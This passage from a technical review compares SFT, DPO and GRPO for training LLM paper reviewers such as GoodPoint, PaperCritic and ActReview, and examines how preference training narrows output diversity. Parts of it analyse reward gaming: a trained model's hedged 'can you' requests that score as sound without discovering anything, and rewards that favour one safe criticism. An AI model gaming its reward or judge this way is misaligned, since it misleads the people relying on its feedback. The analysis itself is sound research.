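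Geng and colleagues used an even stricter control. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 3-billion-parameter sibling answer the same prompts, then trained the larger model with DPO, marking its own answers as preferred. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preferences lowered the score to 63.2 instead, and SFT on the larger model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. Both DPO runs used the same texts, so the small difference between them must come from which answers were marked as preferred.

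Experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gave a very different result. They compared continued SFT on a set of high-quality answers with DPO that used the same answers as the chosen texts and the current model's own output as the rejected ones. The starting model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chatbot answers. SFT raised the score to 18.7 and DPO to 19.0 on one dataset, and to 35.8 and 37.6 on the other. SFT alone therefore produced more than 90 per cent of DPO's improvement on both datasets. The scores are averages over three training runs. The paper also proves that the two methods are nearly equivalent in this setting when β is small.

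The quality of the chosen texts probably explains much of the disagreement. A model has little to gain from imitating its own answers, so any improvement in the experiment by Geng and colleagues had to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. When the chosen answers are much better than the model's own, imitation can produce most of the improvement. GoodPoint looks more like this second case, because its human comments scored well above Qwen3-8B's on grounding and prioritisation. However, its rejected texts didn't come from the current model, so the proof doesn't apply to GoodPoint.

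GoodPoint-SFT had also been trained already to imitate successful human comments, and its predicted success had risen by only about 15 per cent. Another short round of imitation seems unlikely to have raised predicted success by a further 60 per cent. The preference pairs are therefore a plausible cause of most of the extra success, including that of novel feedback. The change in the mix of aligned and novel feedback is much harder to attribute to them, because merged lists would shift the mix in the same direction.

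### One training run and two sets of papers

GoodPoint-DPO had lower consensus precision than GoodPoint-SFT in both test periods, by 0.055 on papers from 2020 to 2025 and by 0.037 on those from 2026. Its recall was 0.022 lower on the older papers but 0.008 higher on the newer ones. Moving from SFT to DPO therefore reduced the share of feedback that matched the consensus in both periods, but did not consistently make the model miss more of what reviewers agreed on.

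List length might explain the change in recall. Sampling five items per paper limits long lists but can't lengthen short ones, so GoodPoint-SFT, with 4.15 items on average, had fewer chances to match the consensus.

On the older papers, GoodPoint-DPO also fell below Qwen3-8B in both precision and recall. This may be because Qwen3-8B had seen some of those papers' reviews during pretraining and later training weakened its memory of them. If so, the 2026 results, which are more favourable to DPO, are the better guide. Qwen3-8B did match the consensus better on the older papers, with a precision of 0.08 against 0.06 in 2026, but that difference could equally come from changes in the papers or in how people review them.

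The published margins of error come from resampling the test papers, so they show how much the scores depend on those papers but not how much the contrast would vary if training were repeated. A second training run with another random seed would process the data in a different order and could produce a different balance between agreement with reviewers and novel criticism. Stopping DPO earlier or later than step 50 could also change that balance.

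The study with paper authors can't show whether DPO caused the novelty, because it left out GoodPoint-SFT. This was understandable, since each volunteer already had 15 comments to rate. Comparing SFT with DPO would also take many more volunteers. If authors accepted 50 per cent of one model's comments and 58 per cent of the other's, a study would need about 600 comments per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each author rated five comments per model, that would take 120 authors. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points in specificity would take about 50 authors. Both estimates treat comments rated by the same person as independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

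### Runs that would separate the causes

The missing comparisons would take little compute by the standards of language-model training, since the original DPO run lasted only 50 steps. Each run below changes one part of the training setup.

| Training run | Result that would weaken the claim about DPO |
|---|---|
| Continue SFT from GoodPoint-SFT, using only the chosen texts from the DPO pairs | Novel feedback rises about as much as it did with DPO |
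| Run DPO on separate reviewers' lists, without merging or removing duplicates | The gain in novel feedback mostly disappears |
| Run DPO without the corruption pairs | The gain mostly disappears, so it depended on that particular data |
| Run DPO directly from Qwen3-8B | Aligned feedback grows faster than novel feedback |
| Reverse the chosen and rejected texts, with no likelihood term | Novel feedback still rises |

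The first run is the most important because it keeps the merged lists and removes the comparison. If DPO still did better than this run, the improvement could come from the rejected texts, which SFT never sees, and not from the particular form of the DPO loss. The distinction may not matter much to someone building a reviewing tool, but it matters for a claim about DPO itself.

Running DPO directly from Qwen3-8B might fail because of the squeezing effect, since human comments are less likely under that model than under GoodPoint-SFT. Such a failure wouldn't show that DPO can't produce novelty. A fairer version would use pairs of Qwen3-8B's own comments, ranked by the same criteria.

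Every run should use at least three random seeds and score the same number of items per paper. Without training anything new, researchers could also rescore the existing models' feedback with a judge from another company and calculate total, aligned and novel success on the same items. They could then divide the novel items into those that match a single reviewer's comment and those that match none. If DPO's gain were mostly in items that one reviewer had raised, merged lists would be a likely explanation. A large gain in items that no reviewer had raised would be much harder to explain that way.

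## Do other trained paper reviewers show the same difference?

Other studies have trained a base model with SFT and then with preference or reward-based methods, and for most of their models the second stage did not reduce agreement with human reviewers. Agreement stayed about the same in a study that used DPO and rose in several that used reinforcement learning, usually because the reward depended on agreement. Unlike GoodPoint, these studies didn't divide feedback into aligned and novel items, so the comparison relies on related measures, such as shared wording with a reviewer's comment or coverage of known faults.

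### DPO without a move away from reviewers

*RbtAct* is the closest to GoodPoint in design, because it also used authors' replies and ran DPO after SFT. Its model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives a paper and one of seven subjects, such as theory or writing, and writes a single comment. SFT used 13,300 human comments from ICLR 2024, 1,900 on each subject. For DPO, GPT-5 sorted the authors' replies into five grades: a revision already made, a specific plan, a vague promise, a defence without changes, and an attempt to deflect the point. Two comments on the same paper and subject formed a pair if their grades differed, and the one with the better grade became the chosen text. This gave 21,822 pairs.

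Three experienced reviewers then used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the models' comments on 50 ICLR 2025 papers. The researchers also used four standard measures of overlap to compare the models' wording with one human comment on each of 700 papers.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability, rated by people | 3.28 | 3.46 |
| Specificity, rated by people | 4.01 | 4.08 |
| Grounding in the paper, rated by people | 4.16 | 4.30 |
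| Helpfulness, rated by people | 4.24 | 4.26 |
| Overlap with the human comment: BLEU | 14.93 | 14.62 |
| Overlap with the human comment: ROUGE-L | 12.33 | 12.64 |
| Overlap with the human comment: METEOR | 11.53 | 11.65 |
| Overlap with the human comment: chrF | 18.51 | 18.57 |

The gain in actionability was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the gain in helpfulness was not. An LLM judge also rated the DPO model's comment more actionable than the SFT model's for about two thirds of 105 papers. DPO therefore mainly improved actionability, which the preference pairs rewarded.

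Three of the four overlap scores rose slightly after DPO, which is some evidence, though not strong, that DPO doesn't generally pull a model away from what reviewers write. Overlap scores can miss the same criticism made in different words, and comparison with a single human comment doesn't measure what several reviewers agreed on. The prompt also fixes the subject, so the model can't switch from experiments to theory. It could still have moved from a common concern to a rare one within a subject, as it did on the flood paper when it moved from A (more datasets) to D (the leaking data split).

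A control in the same study suggests that the judge's ratings are lenient. The researchers used each test paper's text to search the training data for human comments on the same subject, and submitted the closest match unchanged, although it was about a different paper. The judge gave these comments 3.45 for specificity and 3.80 for grounding, only 0.14 below the SFT model on both. A comment on a different paper can fit the test paper only by luck or by being general, so comments that would fit many papers must be able to earn much of the score.

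The *RbtAct* data also show the size of the conflict between acceptance and importance. Authors responded to 45 per cent of comments on experiments, evaluation, theory, novelty and reproducibility by defending their work without changing anything, but did so for only 21 per cent of comments on writing and presentation. Pairing comments on the same subject keeps most of this imbalance out of the DPO data.

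In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested DPO on a different kind of label. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT, then trained it further with either DPO or reinforcement learning. They consider authors' replies too noisy, so they had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, label each item for two qualities. An item is *sound* if its premises are correct, and *substantive* if it raises a moderate or serious concern that a main claim of the paper, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. Concern D is both. Concern C, about undefined symbols, is sound but not substantive, and E is unsound if the paper does report its running times.

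Each of the 5,238 DPO pairs had two equally long lists, with two more sound items, or two more substantive ones, in the chosen list than in the rejected list. Assuming the results follow the order in which the paper lists the same methods elsewhere, 23.0 per cent of the SFT model's items were both sound and substantive, compared with 20.6 per cent after DPO. The share of known good criticisms that the model covered rose from 25.6 to 26.5 per cent. With 100 test papers and one training run, either difference could easily be chance.

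DPO did not reduce coverage here, but it also did not produce anything like the 60 per cent rise in predicted success that GoodPoint reported for its DPO stage. One possible reason is that three of GoodPoint's five corruptions changed only how specific or polite a comment was. A model has to understand the paper to tell a sound criticism from an unsound one, and a small model may not learn to do that from a few thousand fixed pairs.

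### Reinforcement learning on the model's own feedback

Many of the newer paper reviewers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) after SFT instead of DPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

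Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As in DPO, a penalty usually keeps the model close to the one it started from.

Suppose a model reviews the flood paper eight times. One answer contains D and scores 0.9, while the other seven score 0.5. The answer with D has an advantage of 2.6 and each of the others has −0.4, so training strongly reinforces the one answer with D. But if none of the eight answers contains D, they all score 0.5, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the paper. A model that raises D in 10 per cent of its answers will produce it at least once in 57 per cent of groups of eight, compared with 8 per cent for a model that raises it in 1 per cent of its answers.

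GRPO adjusts only text that the model already writes, so it should be less prone to the squeezing effect than DPO on human comments. With DPO on human comments, D can be in the training data because a reviewer wrote it, even if the model never would.

*ActReview* combines GRPO with rubric rewards, which score an answer against a written list of criteria. The model, Qwen3-8B-Base, receives a paper and a category of weakness. It states what is wrong and then, as a separate task, suggests how to revise the paper. GPT-5.4 prepared the training data by rewriting reviewers' comments, using the authors' replies to work out concrete revisions. SFT used 90 per cent of these examples and GRPO the other 10 per cent.

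GPT-5.4 also wrote a separate rubric for each GRPO example. It worked from a human-written reference answer, its own reference answer and several attempts by the SFT model, so the criteria reflect both what a good answer contains and the mistakes this model tends to make. During training, the model wrote eight answers per prompt. Answers that broke a hard requirement scored zero, and the rest received a weighted score. For the flood paper, a rubric might require the answer to name the random split and explain how to separate whole floods, so "the evaluation may be unreliable" would get little credit.

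| Measure | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses: similarity of meaning to the reference | 47.9 | 52.1 |
| Suggestions: similarity of meaning to the reference | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Suggestions: shared wording (ROUGE-L) | 35.5 | 37.5 |
| Suggestions: shared wording (BLEU) | 34.1 | 36.8 |
| Diagnoses per answer | 1.74 | 1.24 |
| Specificity of diagnoses | 0.96 | 0.57 |

GRPO brought the model closer to the references on most measures, as expected, since the reference answers helped shape the rubrics used in the reward. The references were GPT-5.4's rewrites of human comments, so the scores measure agreement with reviewers only indirectly.

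The paper's discussion lists specificity as an improvement over SFT, but its results show specificity falling by 41 per cent. The SFT model's score of 0.96 appears again in a separate ablation, so it is unlikely to be a misprint. The GRPO model did beat the best outside system, which scored 0.39, and the claim may refer to that comparison. The GRPO model also made 29 per cent fewer diagnoses per answer than the SFT model, which could explain part of the drop if the score adds up details over the whole answer. If the scores are taken at face value, the second stage made the diagnoses more like the references but less specific, the reverse of what happened in GoodPoint.

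In 50 hard cases where the authors' reply only partly addressed the criticism, the GRPO model extended or rejected the authors' solution 66 per cent of the time, so its closer resemblance did not mean that it was only copying.

### The reward matters more than the algorithm

The *ActReview* researchers also ran GRPO with three different rewards, starting from the same SFT model. GPT-5.4 scored the results.

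| Training | Diagnosis: accuracy | Diagnosis: overall | Suggestion: actionability | Suggestion: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, one fixed rubric for every example | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, judge's score without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, a separate rubric for each example | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

With a fixed rubric, GRPO was slightly worse than SFT alone on three of the four scores, but with a rubric for each example it was 6 to 12 points better. A fixed rubric can include "a specific, well-grounded criticism" as a criterion, but it can't identify the random split as what matters in the flood paper. The size of the gain is uncertain because GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics, scored the answers during training and then judged the finished models. In other comparisons, which did not include the SFT model, people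 generally preferred the GRPO model to earlier review generators and rated its diagnoses about as technically accurate as those of GPT-5.1.

The same pattern appeared a year earlier in *ReviewRL* by Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on reviews with written-out reasoning, then trained it with Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning method. Half of the reward depended on the format and on how close the model's rating came to the average human rating. The other half depended on whether an LLM judge preferred the model's review to a reference review. A different judge scored the review text from 1 to 5.

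| Judged quality of the review | SFT only | Rating and format reward only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a plausible human review | 4.01 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Coverage of topics | 4.07 | 4.05 | 4.36 |
| Correctness of claims | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.52 |
| Depth of analysis | 3.99 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Actionable insights | 3.97 | 3.90 | 4.12 |

Reinforcement learning on ratings and format alone left the quality of the written feedback unchanged from SFT. Adding the judge's preference to the reward improved every quality, including similarity to human reviews. However, all the scores rose together, so the judge may just have formed a better general impression. The ratings are firmer evidence of agreement, because Zeng and colleagues could check them against human reviewers' ratings of 472 papers. The rank correlation with the average human rating rose from 0.34 after SFT to 0.63 with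 the full reward.

A reward based on human preferences can also steer a model away from criticism. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) built a reward from nine measures of a review, including how much of it is criticism, how many suggestions it makes and how many words it shares with the manuscript. They trained one model with equal weights and another with weights estimated from people's votes between pairs of reviews. Shared words received 96 per cent of the estimated weight, and criticism received the minimum. They found that the equally weighted reward led to more substantive feedback. Shared vocabulary probably went along with something the voters valued, such as close attention to the paper, and the training then rewarded the vocabulary itself.

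*ReviewGuard* (2026) fine-tunes a model on 20,861 reviews, then trains it using GRPO with a reward based on papers' long-term impact rather than on reviewers' opinions. A model trained this way should agree with reviewers only to the extent that reviewers predict impact.

### Does SFT copy only the style of reviewers?

GoodPoint credits SFT with learning what reviewers agree on. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) are much harsher in *IntelliAsk*, concluding that SFT copies reviewers' phrasing and tone without improving the substance. Their models write questions for authors. Experts gave each question one point for requiring real thought, one for citing evidence from the paper and one for being anchored in its content. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these ratings, which it did correctly 72 per cent of the time, and used it for reinforcement learning.

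According to the *IntelliAsk* project page, models trained with SFT scored between 0.03 and 0.10 out of 3 on this reward model, while the best model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.55. But the latter has 32 billion parameters and the model that Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned on reviewers' questions has 7 billion, so the difference combines the effects of training and size. The larger model was also trained to score well on this same reward model.

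The results were more modest when people rated the questions. Questions from human reviewers averaged 1.57 points, compared with 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.66 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Even after reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored well below human reviewers and also below o3, an older general-purpose model without special training.

Two other results suggest that models learn more than tone from SFT when the examples contain more than tone. *ActReview* compares SFT on raw review comments with SFT on versions rewritten by GPT-5.4. Training on the rewritten comments raised the specificity of the diagnoses from 0.27 to 0.96, and a score for citing specific evidence in suggestions from 0.05 to 3.31. Both runs used the same objective, so better examples alone produced a larger difference than the one between SFT and GRPO.

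Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on items labelled sound and substantive. After SFT, the share of such items in the models' feedback doubled, from 11.3 to 23.0 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 13.0 to 26.0 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model. But SFT did not reliably improve agreement with the references. The share of reference criticisms covered rose from 4.9 to 28.7 per cent in the larger model and fell from 29.6 to 25.6 per cent in the smaller one, partly because the smaller model wrote fewer items.

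### Rewarding quality and coverage together

The PaperCritic model was trained with GRPO, using the F1 score of each list of feedback as the reward. Recall is the share of the reference criticisms that the list matches. Precision is the share of items that are sound and substantive. Separate models check whether an item's premises are correct and whether the item threatens a main claim. Unlike in the GoodPoint study, an item doesn't have to match a reference criticism to count towards precision.

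Suppose the reference criticisms of the flood paper are B (a stronger comparison), D and F (the broken river gauges). A model writes A, B, D and E, where A is sound but not substantive and E is false. Its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its reward is 0.57. If it replaces E with a valid and serious criticism that is missing from the references, its precision rises to 3/4 and its reward to 0.71. The replacement would not increase a reward based only on matching. The PaperCritic reward therefore directly encourages good novel criticism, while still penalising a model for omitting reference criticisms.

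Ryu and colleagues added reviews by GPT-5.2 to their human reference reviews to catch faults that the human reviewers had missed. Of the items labelled sound and substantive, 73 per cent came from GPT-5.2. A model can therefore raise its recall without agreeing more with any human reviewer.

GPT-5.4's labels are also harsh on human reviewers. The published proportions imply that about 12 per cent of the human items were both sound and substantive, compared with about 52 per cent of GPT-5.2's, and that at least a third of the human items were unsound. But authors in the GoodPoint test sample had accepted 86 per cent of human comments as valid. Authors have reasons to agree with reviewers, and GPT-5.4 may favour the work of a closely related model. On 226 items labelled by three experts, GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.62 and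 0.60), so its labels are at least no noisier than human ones.

The researchers trained the same SFT model with seven rewards. The scores are percentages averaged over 100 test papers. F1 is averaged the same way, so it can't be calculated from the other two columns.

| Training after SFT | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| Judge's preference over a human review | 24.9 | 34.2 | 23.7 |
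| Shared wording with the references | 24.8 | 35.2 | 23.7 |
| Quality and coverage (PaperCritic) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Quality only, without coverage | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Coverage and substantiveness, without soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Coverage and soundness, without substantiveness | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Coverage, with precision based on matching | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

The two rewards that compare a whole review with existing reviews raised coverage by about ten points and barely affected quality. The PaperCritic reward doubled both coverage and quality. PaperCritic's F1 of 45.1 was also higher than the 39.1 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a far larger model. Opus 5 covered 73.8 per cent of the references, but only 29.3 per cent of its items were sound and substantive. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader instead of GPT-5.4, PaperCritic still led, with 44.4 against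 33.1.

With coverage removed from the reward, the model had no incentive to match the reference criticisms. Nearly two thirds of its items were sound and substantive, the best result in the table, but it found only 10.3 per cent of the known faults. These scores do not necessarily show that the model produced much valid new criticism. The test papers have about six reference criticisms each, so this recall means about 0.6 matches per paper. A model that made one safe criticism of each paper and then stopped would score roughly the same, with 0.65 good items and about 0.6 matches per paper. A reward for precision alone would encourage this behaviour because it gives no credit for a second good item.

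The reward in the last row counts an item as good only if it matches a reference, so it trains the model purely to agree, much as GoodPoint's consensus score measures agreement. Coverage nearly doubled, from 25.6 to 47.5 per cent, but the share of sound and substantive items did not improve. An unmatched item lowers this reward equally whether it is a discovery or a mistake, so the reward does little to train the model to check its facts. PaperCritic's own reward led to twice the precision and slightly higher recall. At least in this experiment, crediting good criticism outside the references did not reduce agreement with them.

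It is unclear how much of PaperCritic's good feedback is novel. It wrote about eight items per paper, of which about 3.8 were sound and substantive, and it covered about 3.1 reference criticisms. These averages don't suggest that many good items fell outside the references, but we can't calculate the number from them, because several items can match one reference criticism and one item can match several.

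The gains carried over to papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On 50 papers from the study by Kim and colleagues, SFT raised F1 from 22.7 to 26.8, and reinforcement learning raised it to 58.7, with large improvements in both precision and recall. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with a review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest general-purpose model in the main test, and five preferred PaperCritic's. Each expert also picked the five best items across both reviews, and these picks were split almost evenly, with 19 of 35 from PaperCritic.

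Some of the measured improvement may come from how the model phrases its criticisms. Its reviews were twice as long as the SFT model's, with about 156 tokens per item instead of 94, and an item counts as a match only if it is at least as specific as the reference. The phrase "can you" appeared in 72 per cent of its items and in none of the SFT model's. Items with that phrase were 15.5 percentage points more likely to count as sound than its other items. A request for evidence is harder to get wrong than an accusation because it makes fewer claims. A reviewer can ask "Can you show that no flood appears in both the training and the test data?" without having checked the split. An author might find the question just as useful, but a model could ask it of every paper without discovering anything about any of them.

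## Why would DPO add novelty when preference training often narrows a model's output?

GoodPoint-DPO produced more novel feedback than GoodPoint-SFT, yet many studies have found that preference training makes a model's outputs more alike. Kirk and colleagues reported this in 2023 for reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method with the same objective as DPO. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), they found that the training made summaries less varied, both for a single text and across texts, but made no meaningful difference to the variety of answers to general instructions.

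These findings are compatible with GoodPoint's, because a model can move away from what the reviewers wrote and still give almost the same feedback every time. But a loss of diversity would limit how much new criticism a model could offer, so the size and causes of that loss matter for the claim about DPO.

### How much variety preference training removes

Most studies sample several outputs for the same prompt and compare their embeddings. *Semantic diversity* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of outputs, so a score of 0 means all the outputs have the same meaning.

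In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. Semantic diversity fell from 0.46 after SFT to 0.24 after DPO, while the rate at which an LLM judge preferred the model's summary to a human one rose from 60 to 90 per cent.

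In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the same researchers investigated which stage of training removes the variety. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published every stage of its training, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to stories. One line of models, Think, was trained on reasoning written out by two other models. The other, Instruct, started from Think's SFT model and was trained further on examples from more sources. The table shows how much of the untrained model's semantic diversity remained after each stage.

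| Olmo 3 line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both the Instruct and Think lines. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left after SFT. A third group of models, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93 per cent of their variety. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found the opposite in two earlier OLMo models, where DPO reduced variety much more than SFT.

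Other results show a much smaller loss. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on general instructions and then applied several preference methods. At a temperature of 1, semantic diversity averaged 0.28 over their four general test sets after SFT and 0.26 after DPO. A combined score that also covered differences in wording and logic was 0.47 for both. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because the model had learned only from instruction-following data, which would fit Kirk and colleagues' results.

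Temperature made a far larger difference. On the main test set, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 cut the SFT model's combined score from 0.47 to 0.14. Mun and colleagues sampled at 0.7, so measuring GoodPoint's diversity at another temperature could give quite different figures.

The Olmo results suggest that DPO's effect on GoodPoint depends on how varied GoodPoint-SFT already was. Skobelev and colleagues found that SFT moves a model's diversity towards that of its training data. On three large surveys, three of the four small chat models they tested repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After SFT on enough of the survey answers, all four repeated answers about as often as people did. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers, and SFT made those models less varied.

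They also prove that the gap has a limit. If p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's, then

|repetition in q − repetition in p| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where repetition is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. This is the forward divergence that SFT minimises, so a model that imitates people closely enough must also be about as varied as they are. With less data it need not be. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT narrows what models write, and they attribute this partly to neglect of uncommon patterns in the training data.

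GoodPoint-SFT learned from thousands of human reviewers rather than from two other models, so it probably resembled Instruct more than Think. DPO would then have had plenty of variety to remove.

Diversity also depends on where the preferred texts come from. When Karouzos and colleagues replaced the human preferences in their summarisation study with pairs that always favoured a larger model's summary, semantic diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for DPO and similar methods. About 10 per cent of the summaries then followed a single template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 per cent of human summaries. The LLM judge did not penalise this, because each summary was fluent when read by itself. GoodPoint should face less of this risk because its chosen comments were originally written by people, although GPT-4.1 rewrote each one to stand alone.

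### Why preferences concentrate a model's output

A model can maximise average reward by always giving the output with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to this objective and argues that the penalty for leaving the reference model merely opposes that objective.

For the flood paper, we can measure the narrowing by the effective number of concerns, 1/c, where c is the probability that two independent comments raise the same concern. This number is 5 when a model raises all five concerns equally often and 1 when it always raises the same one. It is 3.1 for the reviewers' mixture, in which half of the comments raise concern A.

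Suppose that the preference pairs imply the same reward for A (more datasets) and D (the leaking data split), 0.2 higher than for the other three concerns, and that β is 0.1. Under the formula for the ideal DPO model, D rises from 10 to 15 per cent, but A rises from 50 to 76 per cent and the effective number of concerns falls to 1.6. A remains five times as common as D despite their equal reward, because training multiplies both starting probabilities by the same factor. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning for reasoning, where training neglects correct solutions that the reference model rarely produces.

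Switching the penalty between reverse and forward KL divergence does not necessarily prevent narrowing. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, both tend to make a concentrated distribution the target of training. A model can therefore narrow even when training works as intended.

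Raters' preferences are another cause of narrowing. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues (not the *Transcendence* group) reported that raters prefer text to which a language model already assigns high probability, even among equally correct answers. They call this *typicality bias*. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would preserve this bias, so collecting more ratings would not remove it.

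Even a slight bias towards familiar comments can narrow a model's output substantially. Suppose raters find all five concerns equally good, but their preferences include a bonus for familiarity equal to 0.05 times the logarithm of a comment's probability under the reference model. With β at 0.1, ideal training raises every starting probability to the power 1.5 and rescales the results. A rises from 50 to 66 per cent, D falls from 10 to 6 per cent, and the effective number of concerns falls from 3.1 to 2.1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.67 would make the same change, but training makes it part of the model.

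Typicality bias should be weaker in GoodPoint than in training on chatbot ratings, because nobody chose between two comments by which read better. The corruption pairs also include generic and vague rewrites as rejected examples, which discourages familiar text, although quality checks removed many of those pairs. Authors may still find familiar requests easier to accept, and the real pairs would then teach the model that preference. The pressure from reward maximisation applies to GoodPoint as to any DPO model, but stopping after 50 steps probably limited it.

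### A model can be novel and repetitive

On the flood paper, novelty and diversity can rise or fall separately. In the table, everything outside the consensus concerns, A and B, counts as novel, assuming the authors would accept every comment. The DPO rows show ideal training from the reviewers' frequencies with β at 0.1.

| Model | Share of A | Share of D | Novel comments | Effective number of concerns |
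|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reviewers' frequencies | 50% | 10% | 30% | 3.1 |
| DPO, D preferred by 0.2 | 31% | 45% | 57% | 3.1 |
| DPO, D preferred by 0.4 | 8% | 86% | 89% | 1.3 |
| DPO, A preferred by 0.2 | 88% | 2% | 7% | 1.3 |
| Always raises D | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Raises C, D and E equally | 0% | 33% | 100% | 3.0 |

A mild preference for D nearly doubles the novel share and leaves diversity unchanged, because D replaces another criticism as the model's most frequent one. A stronger preference raises novelty further, but diversity falls sharply. A model that always raises D is as novel as possible by GoodPoint's definition, but running it again would give an author no new criticism.

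Preference training can thus narrow a model around an unusual criticism as easily as around a common one.

It is unknown which of these rows GoodPoint-DPO resembles, because Mun and colleagues did not measure how much its feedback varies when it reviews the same paper repeatedly. Their analysis by subject gives only indirect evidence. Novel feedback increased on ten of eleven subjects after DPO, so the model did not settle on one subject for all papers. It could still have raised the same few points within each subject, or produced the same list every time it reviewed a given paper.

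Measuring this would require no new training. Each GoodPoint model could review the same papers 16 times, and the study's existing matching procedure could then count the distinct concerns. Counting distinct wordings would be misleading because a model could ask for more datasets in many different ways. Karouzos and colleagues found that the final Olmo Think model told more similar stories than the untrained Olmo model, but in more varied language. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

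The list format complicates comparison with most diversity studies, which compare separate answers to one prompt. A GoodPoint model writes several criticisms in one answer, where it is probably less likely to repeat itself. Suppose it lists B, C, D, E and F every time it reviews the flood paper. The runs would be identical, but an author who ran it once would still get five different criticisms. Low diversity across runs therefore matters less to that author than to one who wants more criticisms from further runs.

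Asking for a list is also close to a known remedy for narrow output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked chat models to choose at random among equally likely options. The models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls, though they could describe the correct probabilities. *Verbalized sampling*, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, uses that ability. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one at random from the list (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A reviewing tool could ask for twenty possible criticisms in this way and keep the ones that pass checking, without being retrained.

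### Less variety can mean more usable criticism

Some of the variety that preference training removes is mistakes. Suppose a model writes 16 different comments on the flood paper, and only two are worth making. After preference training, it raises eight different concerns twice each, and four of them are worth making. It is half as diverse by the measure above, but it gives the author twice as many useful criticisms.

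Karouzos and colleagues tested how often this happens by measuring diversity again among correct outputs only, on six tasks with checkable answers. If diversity had fallen only because the models made fewer mistakes, the loss would have disappeared. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained, so nearly all the lost diversity had been in wrong answers. On a second set, 38 per cent remained. Between 57 and 64 per cent remained for mathematics, and 83 per cent for instructions about the format of an answer, so most of the diversity lost on those tasks had been in correct answers.

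They also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, which measured diversity only among high-quality outputs and found that preference-tuned models kept more of it than other models. This is a better measure than overall diversity for someone who plans to discard bad comments.

GoodPoint's results would fit this pattern. GoodPoint-DPO gained in novel feedback mostly because its points outside the consensus passed the success test more often, and a model can improve in that way while raising a narrower range of concerns. Such narrowing would not show up in the novel rate, which counts every successful item in full even if the model would make the same comment on every run.

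Narrowing is more dangerous when a model's most common output is wrong. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues took 16 answers from each model and chose the most frequent. For every model, this was less accurate than taking its single most likely answer. If a reviewing model wrongly complains that the flood paper omits its running times, it may repeat the complaint over many runs, and a user could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

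### Methods that reward rarity or spread

Several variants of preference training are designed to keep unusual outputs or spread probability more evenly across possible outputs. Their developers have mostly tested them on stories, general prompts or problems with checkable answers, not on criticism.

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three preference-training methods that reward rarity. Diverse Preference Optimization builds its preference pairs by selecting for answers that are both good and rare. Creative Preference Optimization uses novelty and surprise, alongside usefulness, as criteria for the better answer. A method by Chung and colleagues keeps the pairs the same but changes the objective to give more weight to unusual answers.

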